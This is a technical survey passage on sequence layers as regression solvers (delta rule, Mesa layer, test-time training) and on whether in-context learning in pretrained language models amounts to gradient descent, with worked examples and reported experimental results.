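In the constructions and regression experiments above, each layer takes one step of an algorithm over the whole context. A single layer can also run an optimizer along the sequence. Such a layer keeps a matrix $S$ of fast weights, which change with every token while the trained weights stay fixed. From here on, $S$ no longer means $X^\top X$. For token $t$, the layer computes a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$, updates $S$ to $S_t$ so that $Sk_t$ moves towards $v_t$, and outputs $S_tq_t$.

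Optimization across layers takes one step per layer and carries its estimate in the residual stream. Optimization along the sequence takes one step per token and carries its estimate in $S$. Each layer starts its own $S$ from scratch, with its own keys and values, so a 24-layer model reading 1,000 tokens could contain 24 separate runs of 1,000 steps.

### Three ways to update a memory

The simplest inner loss is $-v^\top Sk$, which is low when $Sk$ points the same way as $v$. Its gradient is $-vk^\top$, so a step of size $\beta$ gives

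$$S \leftarrow S + \beta\, vk^\top.$$

If the matrix starts at zero and $\beta = 1$, these steps add up to $\sum_i v_ik_i^\top$, the matrix that linear attention builds. The loss has no minimum, and storing the same pair twice doubles what the layer reads back.

The squared error $\frac12\|Sk - v\|^2$ has the gradient $(Sk - v)k^\top$, which gives the delta rule:

$$S \leftarrow S - \beta\,(Sk - v)k^\top.$$

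The layer computes what the memory returns for the key, then writes only the correction. If the key has length 1 and $\beta = 1$, the updated memory returns exactly the new value for that key. DeltaNet, a sequence layer from 2021, uses this rule.

Both losses concern only the latest pair. The Mesa layer instead minimizes the error on all pairs so far, plus a penalty:

$$S_t = \arg\min_S\; \frac12\sum_{i\le t}\|Sk_i - v_i\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|S\|^2.$$

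Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$S_t = G_t\,(H_t + \lambda I)^{-1}, \qquad G_t = \sum_{i\le t} v_ik_i^\top, \quad H_t = \sum_{i\le t} k_ik_i^\top.$$

The layer needs only these two running sums, so it doesn't have to keep the old tokens.

Suppose the keys are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, with values 1 and 0. Linear attention stores $(1, 0)$ for the first pair and adds nothing for the second, whose value is 0. The delta rule with $\beta = 1$ also stores $(1, 0)$ for the first pair. That memory returns 0.6 for the second key, so the rule subtracts $0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8)$.

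| Rule | Stored memory | Reading for the first key (correct: 1) | Reading for the second key (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0.6 |
| Delta rule | $(0.64, -0.48)$ | 0.64 | 0 |
| Least squares (Mesa layer, $\lambda = 0$) | $(1, -0.75)$ | 1 | 0 |

After its second update, the delta rule fits the second pair but no longer fits the first. If the pairs came in the opposite order, it would end at $(1, 0)$, while the other two rules give the same result in either order. If the sequence repeated both pairs, the delta rule's reading for the first key would rise to 0.87 after the second pass and 0.95 after the third.

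The inner loss of linear attention is also ambiguous. *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) derives the same matrix as a single gradient step from zero on the squared error over all the pairs. The two losses have the same gradient at $S = 0$, so we can't tell from the layer's output which one it descends.

### Sequence layers as regression solvers

Wang and colleagues derive many sequence layers from three choices: how much weight each past pair gets, what kind of function maps keys to values, and which algorithm fits that function. Linear attention is least squares with $H_t$ replaced by the identity, which is correct only if the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Many recent layers also multiply $S$ by a forget gate, a number between 0 and 1, before each write, which corresponds to giving older pairs less weight in the regression. In this framework, softmax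 attention is a form of Nadaraya–Watson regression, which involves no iteration.

Test-time-training layers, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024, can replace the matrix $S$ with a small neural network and update its weights by gradient steps. The layer in *Switching Linear Attention* (Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps several matrices and gives each a delta-rule update in proportion to the probability that it generated the new value. At equal memory size, this layer imitated a softmax attention head better than DeltaNet did.

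These derivations show that a layer's update has the form of a regression step. Whether a language model benefits from solving the regression more accurately is an empirical question, and von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, tested it with models of a billion parameters. The original Mesa layer updated the inverse $R_t = (H_t + \lambda I)^{-1}$ one token at a time by recursive least squares:

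$$R_t = R_{t-1} - \frac{R_{t-1}k_tk_t^\top R_{t-1}}{1 + k_t^\top R_{t-1}k_t}.$$

This method could not run in parallel along the sequence during training, and it became unstable with forget gates. MesaNet instead uses conjugate gradient to solve $(H_t + \Lambda)q^* = q_t$ for each query, where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of penalties. It then applies linear attention's memory $G_t$ to $q^*$. In the example, with no penalty, the query $(0.6, 0.8)$ becomes $(0, 1.25)$, and applying the memory $(1, 0)$ to it correctly gives 0.

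The next table compares three layers with forget gates, each used in the same architecture. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so lower is better.

| Layer | Inner update | Perplexity on SlimPajama | Accuracy on recall tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | Step on $-v^\top Sk$ | 10.99 | 39.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet | Step on squared error | 10.89 | 39.5% |
| MesaNet | Regularized least squares | 10.83 | 41.8% |

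Solving the regression to high accuracy lowers perplexity by only 1.5% compared with the crudest rule. It helps more on recall, where the model must find facts in the prompt, but a softmax transformer scored 52.3% there.

MesaNet normally ran 30 solver iterations. Cutting the number in every head raised the loss, mostly on later tokens. Stopping each solve at a fixed accuracy instead matched the original performance with about nine iterations on average. In one or two heads per layer, the condition number grew along the sequence, so those heads needed more iterations. A working solver should behave this way, but MesaNet's solver was built into the model by design.

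### Next-token prediction with both kinds of step

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, looked for a solver that training had produced. Their basic task was a noisy version of the one that Sander and colleagues studied, in which each sequence follows $s_{t+1} = Ws_t$ with its own matrix $W$. A model can estimate $W$ by least squares from the vectors so far.

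Each position has its own regression problem, with one more example than the position before it. If every token again holds both $s_t$ and $s_{t-1}$, a linear attention layer can take a gradient step on all these problems at once, because the causal mask gives each position exactly the examples in its problem. Each additional layer can take another step on the same problems.

A second layer of the same kind no longer takes a correct gradient step. It adds up errors that earlier positions computed with their own estimates of $W$, which rest on fewer examples. Von Oswald and colleagues avoid this by using most of the layers to correct the query. Let $H_t$ now be the sum of $s_is_i^\top$ over the examples at position $t$, plus a penalty $\lambda I$. Starting from $\tilde s = s_t$, each layer computes

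$$\tilde s \leftarrow s_t + (I - H_t)\,\tilde s.$$

If the eigenvalues of $H_t$ lie between 0 and 2, $\tilde s$ approaches $H_t^{-1}s_t$. One gradient step from zero with this corrected query then gives the regularized least-squares prediction. The causal mask doesn't interfere with this calculation, because each update uses only the original inputs from earlier tokens, not their intermediate results. MesaNet later did the same kind of calculation within a single layer.

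After training on next-token prediction, one layer of linear attention behaved like one gradient step, and fitting the step's learning rate and starting weights reproduced the layer's outputs perfectly. A six-layer network had nearly the same error as six iterations of the query-correcting method, whose settings were tuned for accuracy and not to imitate the network. Linear probes recovered the next vector and the corrected query better from deeper layers. The six-layer network's weights were so regular that 16 numbers per head could replace 3,200 with almost no loss. However, von Oswald and colleagues could not match this compressed formula exactly to the method they had derived, so the algorithm is only partly identified.

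Softmax transformers with feed-forward networks and ordinary tokens showed similar patterns. The first layer copied each previous vector into the current token, which builds the required pairs. When the vectors had enough dimensions, replacing any one later softmax layer with a fitted linear one barely changed the predictions. Networks with three and seven layers had almost the same error at each context length as three and seven iterations of the query-correcting method. This match is more informative than one at the optimum, where many methods agree, but the experiments did not test whether later layers would correct an edited intermediate query.

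On new prompts that gave regression examples as $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$, the trained models paired every token with the next one, so they learned from spurious pairs such as $(y_1, x_2)$ as well as real ones. Their error briefly rose before it fell, and ordinary least squares on the same overlapping pairs showed the same rise. Nothing in training had rewarded this mistake, so the match is further evidence that the models fit a linear map from each token to the next.

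Even with one layer, the learned algorithm depends on the data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) gives a condition under which training a single linear attention layer leads to a gradient step, and shows that without this condition the trained layer generally does not perform plain gradient descent.

### How a causal mask changes what depth computes

Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, worked out where the layer-wise gradient construction ends up if one stacks it under a causal mask. Let $\delta_j$ be the part of target $j$ not yet predicted. Each layer updates it by

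$$\delta_j \leftarrow \delta_j - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i\le j}\delta_i\,x_i^\top x_j.$$

The layers stop changing the residuals only when every one of these sums is zero. The first sum contains only $\delta_1$, so $\delta_1$ must be zero. The second sum then contains only $\delta_2$, which must also be zero, and so on down the sequence. Every position eventually fits its own example exactly. The implicit weights at neighbouring positions differ only by a multiple of the newer input, which leaves one possibility:

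$$w_j = w_{j-1} + \frac{y_j - w_{j-1}^\top x_j}{\|x_j\|^2}\,x_j.$$

This is the delta rule with a full-sized step, a form of online gradient descent. On the two pairs in the table, an infinitely deep stack with a causal mask ends at $(0.64, -0.48)$, and one without the mask ends at $(1, -0.75)$. As depth grows, the masked stack therefore converges to what one delta-rule layer computes in a single pass. With noisy data, more examples don't fix the problem, because the last step always fits the last example's noise.

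With hand-set weights and 40 noiseless examples in 16 dimensions, the error on the examples fell steadily with depth both with and without the mask. But with the mask, the error on new queries stayed above 0.1. Even at infinite depth, it took more than 100 examples to bring that error below 0.01.

Ding and colleagues also trained 24-layer softmax transformers. When all layers shared their weights, the query error was 0.19 with a causal mask and 0.0086 when the examples could all attend to one another. With separate weights for each layer, the errors were 0.016 and 0.0025, so the gap narrowed from 22-fold to about sixfold. In T5 language models pretrained both ways, the largest model scored 39.5% on MMLU exam questions without the causal mask and 30.5% with it, given five examples.

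These gaps show that the mask reduces accuracy, but not that trained causal models run online gradient descent, since a mask also gives each example token less context for any other computation. The query-correcting method avoids the bias, and Fu and colleagues' causal transformers came close to least squares, so training can evidently find something better than stacked layers of the original construction.

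An order-dependent update can also be better than an order-free one. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (Schnurr, Sarnthein et al., 2026) trained models of equal size to classify rows of a table, whose order carries no information. On one benchmark, causal DeltaNet scored 0.886 on ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, compared with 0.883 for linear attention without a mask and 0.890 for softmax attention without a mask. DeltaNet's error correction apparently helped more than linear attention's access to all the rows at once. But DeltaNet got worse on tables more than two to four times as long as those in training, partly because its learned step sizes suited the training length. Shrinking the steps as the table got longer made it more stable, as expected of online gradient descent, which generally needs decreasing steps to settle on noisy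 data.

### A regression memory across layers

The same kind of memory can also run across layers. González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, treat the outputs of earlier layers as values to store. Let $\delta_i$ now be the output of the $i$-th attention or feed-forward part for one token, with the token's embedding as $\delta_0$, and let $k_i$ be a key computed from the residual stream. Apart from a penalty and some learned weights, the memory after part $l$ is

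$$M_l = \arg\min_M \sum_{i=0}^{l}\|\delta_i - Mk_i\|^2.$$

The next part of the network receives the ordinary residual stream plus a value read from this memory, roughly $x_l + M_lq_l$. Recursive least squares is sequential, which suits the depth axis well because layers already have to run one after another.

A model with 400 million parameters reached a validation perplexity of 12.08, compared with 12.73 for a standard transformer and 12.23 for mHC, which keeps several residual streams. At 1.5 billion parameters, the figures were 9.15, 9.48 and 9.25. In shorter training runs, removing the memory raised perplexity by 0.78. Replacing the exact regression solution with the delta rule raised it by only 0.06, and using linear attention's update raised it by 0.07. Over 90% of the benefit therefore came from having a memory that layers can query rather than from solving the regression exactly.

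Every layer of this model takes part in minimizing a known objective, the memory's error in recalling what earlier layers produced. Reducing that error doesn't in itself bring the token's prediction closer to the right answer. When the layers received only what was read from the memory, without the residual stream, perplexity was worse than in a standard transformer.

### Training with gradient ascent

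If a layer works by fitting keys to values, making the fit worse should harm the model. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) tested this on two test-time-training designs, using LaCT for language and novel view synthesis (drawing a scene from a new angle) and ViTTT for image classification. In one experiment, they reversed every inner gradient step and retrained the models from scratch, so the layers increased their inner loss instead of reducing it. In another, they read the memory with each token's key instead of its query.

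| Version | Language, perplexity (lower is better) | New views, decibels (higher is better) | Image classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Neither change did noticeable harm. In a third test, Liu and colleagues added inner steps to trained models without retraining them, which lowered the inner loss but made performance worse. They also found that queries and keys occupied clearly different regions in a trained LaCT model, so the fast network processes queries unlike the inputs it has just fitted. They conclude that these layers do not work by memorizing key-value pairs and retrieving them later.

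They propose that the layers are a form of linear attention. Suppose the fast network is $f(x) = W\phi(x)$, where the last layer $W$ is linear without a bias and $\phi$ stands for everything before it. The gradient of any loss with respect to $W$ is the gradient at the output times $\phi(k)^\top$. One step per token therefore adds one outer product to $W$, and after token $t$ the output is

$$o_t = \Big(W_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{t} g_i\,\phi_i(k_i)^\top\Big)\phi_{t+1}(q_t), \qquad g_i = -\eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial f_i(k_i)}.$$

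This has the form of linear attention with $\phi_i(k_i)$ as keys, $g_i$ as values and $\phi_{t+1}(q_t)$ as the query. $\phi$ has subscripts because the earlier layers of the fast network may change too. Momentum only replaces $g_i$ with a weighted version.

Liu and colleagues then simplified LaCT step by step until only linear attention remained:

| Change, added to all those above it | Perplexity |
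|---|---|
| Original LaCT | 16.43 |
| Update only the last layer of the fast network | 15.93 |
| Remove weight normalization | 16.31 |
| Reduce the fast network to one linear layer | 16.23 |
| Remove the separate learning rate for each token | 16.12 |
| Remove momentum | 15.97 |
| Remove gradient orthogonalization | 16.80 |

The final model was 0.37 worse than the original and 0.87 worse than the best version. Most of the optimizer's extra components were useless or harmful for language. The exception was orthogonalization, a Muon-style form of preconditioning; removing it made the model 0.83 worse. On the image tasks, the fully reduced models stayed within about 0.2 decibels and 0.2 percentage points of the originals.

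### What the surrounding weights can absorb

The gradient-ascent result is weaker evidence against memorization than it looks. LaCT and ViTTT both use the inner loss $-v^\top f(k)$. Gradient ascent on this loss with the value $v$ is the same as gradient descent with the value $-v$, and training can make up for the difference by flipping signs in the learned matrices around the layer. Liu and colleagues give essentially this explanation. A retrained ascent model can therefore compute exactly what the original computes, even if the original is an associative memory, so the experiment would almost certainly have given the same result either way.

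Squared error would be a harder test. After the same sign change in the values, climbing it gives

$$S \leftarrow S + \beta\,(Sk + v)k^\top,$$

which adds what the memory already returns instead of subtracting it. On the two pairs in the worked example, with $\beta = 1$, the memory becomes $(1.36, 0.48)$ and returns 1.36 and 1.2 where the right answers are 1 and 0. Storing the first pair three times in a row would return 1, then 3, then 7. A DeltaNet retrained with gradient ascent could not hide the reversal behind a sign change, so equal performance there would be much stronger evidence that error correction is irrelevant.

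The test with extra inner steps has a similar weakness. In the worked example, a second pass of linear attention stores $(2, 0)$. The total inner loss falls from $-1$ to $-2$, but the readings for the two keys become 2 and 1.2, further from the correct values than before. LaCT normalizes its fast weights, which prevents this growth, but a lower inner loss still need not mean more accurate recall. The models had also not been trained with the extra steps, and even genuine solvers can get worse when they run past their trained depth.

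Using keys as queries does not rule out retrieval either. In the worked example, the keys also serve as queries, and a token can still retrieve values that the layer stored under similar keys. The linear-attention theorem is compatible with memorization, because linear attention is a simple associative memory. The theorem also covers the delta rule, where the value $g_i$ is the memory's current error, so the formula still contains error correction.

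The experiments support the narrower conclusion that a model can use a layer in a way the inner loss does not describe. This can happen because designers choose the inner loss, but ordinary training determines the keys, the values and how later layers use the output.

In image models, fine-tuning the surrounding weights can make up for much of the difference between replacements for softmax attention. *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) replaced softmax attention in a trained classifier that scored 72.05%. With the inherited weights frozen, linear attention scored 3.71% and a test-time-training layer with a gated network scored 67.33%. Fine-tuning all the weights raised the scores to 63.30% and 69.25%, narrowing the gap from about 64 points to about six. The comparison with frozen weights somewhat favors the test-time-training layer, because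 it had new parameters to train and linear attention had none. Linear attention with some extra trainable projections scored 24.39% with the inherited weights frozen and 66.23% after fine-tuning.

Retraining thus shows whether a model can do without a mechanism, but not whether the original model uses it. To test that, researchers could replace one stored value $v_i$ with $v_i'$ in a trained model, without retraining it. For linear attention, the output at a later query $q$ should change by $(v_i' - v_i)\,k_i^\top q$. Under the delta rule, the change should shrink each time a similar key arrives before the query. Confirming these predictions would only verify the layer's arithmetic. To show that the model uses the layer as a memory, researchers would also need to find that the next-token prediction changes to match the new value, and only where the context calls for that item.

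## Whether in-context learning in pretrained language models is gradient descent

Test-time-training layers update a set of fast weights as they process a sequence. Ordinary language models have no such weights, but they also adapt to examples in a prompt. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that the examples affect a model much as fine-tuning its weights on them would. They used off-the-shelf language models and ordinary text, unlike the regression experiments.

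### Attention written as a weight update

Gradient descent changes a linear layer's weights by a sum of error signals times inputs, $\Delta W = \sum_i e_i x_i'^\top$, as in the hand-built gradient step. Each $x'_i$ is a training input, and $e_i$ is the learning rate times the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Applying $\Delta W$ to a new input is therefore linear attention, with the error signals as values, the training inputs as keys and the new input as the query.

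Dai and colleagues apply the same algebra in reverse. They drop the softmax and separate the example tokens $x'_i$ from the rest of the prompt. For a query $q$, attention then gives

$$\Big(W_{\text{ZSL}} + \sum_i (W_Vx_i')(W_Kx_i')^\top\Big)q,$$

where $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ is the matrix that attention would build without any examples ("ZSL" stands for zero-shot learning). The examples add a matrix to it, as training would, and Dai and colleagues call the values $W_Vx_i'$ meta-gradients.

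This is correct for linear attention, but it holds for any weights. In real gradient descent, the error signal $e_i$ depends on how wrong the layer's output is. If the layer already gives the right output for an example, $e_i$ is zero and the example doesn't change the layer. A value $W_Vx_i'$ behaves this way only if training has made it do so. The values are residuals in the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, but the algebra is no reason to expect the same of a pretrained model, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

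### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification datasets, with up to 32 examples in the prompt. To make fine-tuning as similar to prompting as they could, they updated only the key and value matrices, used each example once, and kept the examples in the same order as in the prompt.

They then compared the two in several ways, with these averages for the smaller and larger model:

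- Of the test items that fine-tuning got right and the plain model got wrong, prompting also got 86% and 89% right.
- The changes that prompting and fine-tuning made to the attention outputs had cosines of 0.19 and 0.23, against about zero for random changes.
- The prompted models' attention scores on the query's own tokens had cosines of 0.34 and 0.36 with those of the plain model, and 0.44 and 0.43 with those of the fine-tuned one.
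- Rankings of the example tokens by attention had correlations of 0.19 and 0.21.

The overlap in correct answers is weak evidence, because any accurate method would recover most of fine-tuning's successes. On SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the 1.3-billion-parameter model was right 92.7% of the time when prompted, 73.9% when fine-tuned and 70.5% with neither. Prompting thus gained 22 points and fine-tuning about 3, even though Dai and colleagues had searched through dozens of learning rates for the best one. The two gains would be about equal if prompting had the same effect as this fine-tuning.

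They also modified attention by analogy with momentum, adding a decaying sum of earlier value vectors to its output. In models with 350 million parameters, this lowered perplexity from 15.14 to 15.02 and raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. As they point out, the added term favours recent tokens, and earlier work had already found that such a preference helps language models. The gain is therefore weak evidence about whether attention performs gradient descent.

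### Updating the model or updating a small predictor

Deutch, Magar and colleagues point out in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) that researchers use "gradient descent" for two claims. Dai and colleagues' claim is about the model's own weights, where the loss is the model's error in predicting text and the gradient is taken through the whole network. In the regression work, the weights belong to a small implicit predictor, and the loss is the in-context loss, whose gradient one attention layer can compute.

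Evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the other. A language model could take ten gradient steps on a linear predictor inside its activations without behaving like a fine-tuned copy of itself. A forum post, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, argues that the paper by von Oswald and colleagues is easily mistaken for an explanation of models like GPT, although it studies small models trained on toy tasks.

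### What untrained models score

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison with fine-tuning on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found two problems with the similarity scores.

One is normalization. Dai and colleagues scaled each attention output to length 1 before subtracting the output of the plain model. Let $z$ be the plain output, and suppose that prompting adds a random vector $r$ and fine-tuning an unrelated random vector $r'$, each $\sqrt3$ times as long as $z$. In high dimensions, all three vectors are nearly at right angles, so both new outputs are twice as long as $z$. After scaling, the two changes are

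$$\frac{z + r}{2\|z\|} - \frac{z}{\|z\|} = \frac{r - z}{2\|z\|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{r' - z}{2\|z\|}.$$

Both now contain $-z$, so their cosine is $\|z\|^2/(2\|z\|)^2 = 0.25$. Two unrelated changes can therefore score higher than either average Dai and colleagues reported. Without the scaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

The other problem is the baseline. A network with random weights can't learn from examples in its prompt, so if prompting resembles fine-tuning there too, the resemblance doesn't come from a learned optimizer. Deutch and colleagues tested a fully untrained network and one that kept only the trained embeddings and layer normalization. They also replaced the raw attention scores, which are bound to be similar because both versions start from the same model, with the changes in those scores. The averages over five datasets are:

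| Cosine between the effects of prompting and fine-tuning | Trained model | Trained embeddings only | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in attention outputs | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Change in attention scores | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Training makes no difference for the outputs. The trained model is ahead on the attention scores, but much of its lead comes from one dataset, SST-5. Without SST-5, the averages are 0.20 for the trained model and 0.18 for the random one. Prompting and fine-tuning use the same example texts, which may be enough to push even a random network in somewhat similar directions.

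### Gradients from later layers

Fine-tuning also needs information that isn't available during a forward pass. To update layer 5 of a 24-layer model, it uses gradients propagated back through layers 24 to 6. During a forward pass, the output of layer 5 depends only on layers 1 to 5, whichever tokens it attends to. Deutch and colleagues call this restriction layer causality. They cite a construction in which a large transformer avoids it by simulating the backward pass of a much smaller network, so this is possible in principle, but they know of no evidence that real models work this way.

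They therefore tried a kind of fine-tuning that satisfies the restriction. It applies the model's final readout to each layer's attention output, measures how well the result predicts the next token, and uses the resulting loss to update only that layer. Across six datasets, this raised the similarity with prompting from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention scores.

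The scores are still low. A cosine of 0.17 means the two changes are about 80 degrees apart. Deutch and colleagues also suspect that part of the improvement does not come from layer causality, since the new method produces much larger gradients and they didn't retune the learning rate. However, their measures assume that every layer performs gradient descent on its own weights, so an average over all layers could miss descent that happens in only a few.

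### Order, outputs and sparse weights

Shen and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B. Their argument about example order, described earlier, rules out full-batch gradient descent but not gradient descent on one example at a time. Deutch and colleagues make the same point and note that Dai and colleagues fine-tuned sequentially.

Shen and colleagues also tested training methods that depend on the order of the examples. They put eight news stories with topic labels in ten orders and recorded how much the output probabilities varied. Prompting was far more sensitive to the order than stochastic gradient descent or Adam, both of which update the weights after each small batch. They found the same in Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

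But Shen and colleagues trained for up to 200 passes over the examples and took measurements every 20 passes, which hides most of the order dependence. After one pass over two pairs, for example, the delta rule's memory depends on their order, but after many passes it approaches the same exact fit in either order. A model with billions of parameters can also fit eight examples exactly, and Shen and colleagues did find that sensitivity fell as training went on. A single pass, as Dai and colleagues proposed, could be much more sensitive to order. Ding and colleagues showed that a causal mask can also make a stack of gradient steps depend on order, so the result doesn't rule out descent on an implicit predictor either.

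Differences in accuracy are harder to reconcile with the claim that in-context learning is gradient descent. Fine-tuned on eight examples, LLaMA-7B classified 42% of the news stories and 49% of the SST-2 reviews correctly. Fine-tuned on 512, it got 69% and 75% right, about the same as when it was prompted with a handful of examples. The gap between prompting and fine-tuning didn't change much with model size in a test of LLaMA and of GPT-style models with 1.5 to 6 billion parameters.

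Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens. When a model was prompted with the same examples in two different orders, its predictions shared more of these tokens with each other than with those of a fine-tuned model. But models fine-tuned with different learning rates or for different lengths of time also mostly had little overlap with one another. The low overlap between prompting and fine-tuning is therefore only weak evidence that in-context learning isn't gradient descent.

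To test the implicit-predictor claim, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, and again found a gap. This is a poor stand-in for training an implicit predictor because, in the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, the value matrix never changes while the model reads a prompt, and the loss is a small regression error, not the error in predicting text. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search every part of the model for an implicit predictor.

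Their objection about sparsity is that the construction needs key and query matrices with more than 99.99% zeros, while those in LLaMA are much denser. But the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. Turning the axes by 45 degrees, for example, gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

If we rotate all the token vectors in the same way, a linear attention layer can do the same computation using weight matrices with no zeros. Little in training favors the sparse version. Dense matrices in a pretrained model are therefore evidence against the exact weights in the proof, but not against gradient descent.

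### Context as a change to the feed-forward weights

In July 2025, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, moved the weight update from attention to the feed-forward network and kept the softmax. Let $f$ be the vector that would enter the feed-forward network if the model read the query alone, and $g$ the vector that enters it when the context is present. Let $W$ be the network's first matrix. The change

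$$\Delta W = \frac{W(g - f)f^\top}{\|f\|^2} \qquad\text{gives}\qquad (W + \Delta W)f = Wf + W(g - f) = Wg.$$

So the model without the context but with altered weights does exactly what the original model does with it. $\Delta W$ has rank one, because it is a column times a row, and it is the smallest change that works. For example, if $W$ is the identity, $f = (1, 2)$ and $g = (3, 1)$, then

$$\Delta W = \frac15\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4\\ -1 & -2\end{pmatrix},$$

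and adding $\Delta W f = (2, -1)$ to $f$ gives $(3, 1)$. With a residual connection, the network's output bias has to change as well.

Two papers extended the result to more realistic models. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (December 2025), Innocenti and Achour extended it to every token position, later layers, and normalization before each part of a layer. They tested it on five-layer transformers trained on regression. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (November 2025), Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues applied it to the language models Gemma 3 and Falcon. Gemma has no biases, so they adjusted a scaling vector in its layer normalization instead. Without the prompt, the altered models gave almost the same output probabilities as the originals did with it, and generated the same text.

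The derivation doesn't depend on how attention produced $g$. If $g$ were random, a rank-one change would reproduce its effect too. Dherin and colleagues say that the identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, and even if a recurrent network replaces attention. One of the prompts that Goldwaser and colleagues used was a request for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. It contains no examples, so there is no in-context loss to descend, but the identity still holds. Computing the change also requires first running the model with the prompt to get $g$.

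Dherin and colleagues then describe the change from each token added to the context as a step of gradient descent. As they point out, this too is automatic, because any step is a gradient step on some linear loss chosen to fit it.

Their experiment is more informative than their algebra, which doesn't guarantee the experiment's result. They took a transformer trained on linear regression and fine-tuned its feed-forward weights on the examples in a prompt. The test error fell much as it did under the implicit changes, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. This is some evidence that the model's use of context resembles gradient descent, but only in a model trained for regression. They also found that the implicit changes shrink as the context gets longer, but that would be true of almost any attention layer, since one more token moves an average over $n$ tokens by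 only about $1/n$.

Another mismatch is that fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries, while $\Delta W$ differs for each query token. Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute it for every word generated. Dherin and colleagues tried fitting a single change to many queries at once. In a one-layer regression model, a change fitted to enough queries, up to 100, also worked on new ones. If a fixed change worked as well in a large language model, prompting would be closer to fine-tuning, but that would not show that the change follows the gradient of a loss on the examples.

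### Tests on larger models in 2025 and 2026

*The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) compared the answers of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat with those of two simple classifiers trained on the same examples, logistic regression and $k$-nearest neighbours. Logistic regression is fitted by minimizing a loss, while $k$-nearest neighbours takes a vote among the examples most similar to the query. The language models' answers agreed slightly more with those of $k$-nearest neighbours than with those of logistic regression.

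This is weak evidence against gradient descent. The prompt contained only the nearest examples, and each counted equally, so the "nearest neighbours" answer was the most common label in the prompt. Logistic regression used features from a separate text encoder, whereas an implicit predictor inside a language model would use the model's own features and might give quite different answers.

With ten examples per prompt, all the methods were 88% or 89% accurate on news topics. On SST-2, the two classifiers scored 72% and 73%, while the language models scored between 90% and 93%. The language models evidently used information about sentiment that wasn't in the ten examples.

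Narnoli and Surdeanu also describe a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that rare examples influence language models more than likely ones do. This is relevant to the gap in Dai and colleagues' algebra, because gradient descent takes larger steps when the error is larger. But many other methods behave the same way. For example, someone who has seen nine heads in ten coin tosses estimates the chance of heads at 0.90. Another head raises the estimate to 0.91, while a tail lowers it to 0.82. Zhou and colleagues' finding therefore suggests that surprise matters, but not that gradient descent is the reason.

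A direct test would give a pretrained language model the same regression problems that were given to the small transformers. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (April 2026), Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng described such a test for TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters. They planned to compare its mean squared error on random linear functions with that of one gradient step and of GD++, and then to try sine waves. The paper reports no results for TinyLlama, so it doesn't yet provide evidence for or against either algorithm. Similar average errors would be weak evidence of a shared algorithm, since two methods can be equally inaccurate and make different mistakes. A better test would compare predictions query by query, as von Oswald and colleagues did.

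Chandrupatla and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini model on classifying lists of numbers written as text. GPT-4o-mini was often better at labelling the query than at recovering the label of an example held out from the prompt. These two problems are nearly the same for an algorithm that ignores the order of the examples, so the difference probably comes from noise or the layout of the prompt.

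### Task vectors

According to the most developed rival account, the model uses the examples mainly to identify which task to do. Deutch and colleagues credit this account to Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2023). The model is thought to compress the examples into a single vector, called a task vector or function vector, which steers it to perform the task on the query. Given a few English words with their French translations, for example, the model would recognize the task as translation and use the French it learned in training, rather than learn French from the prompt.

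Shen and colleagues suggest that a prompted model recognizes the task and draws on prior knowledge. This explains why prompting works with so few examples, while fine-tuning LLaMA-7B took hundreds to reach a similar accuracy. It also fits the results on SST-2, where language models beat classifiers that had only the examples to learn from.

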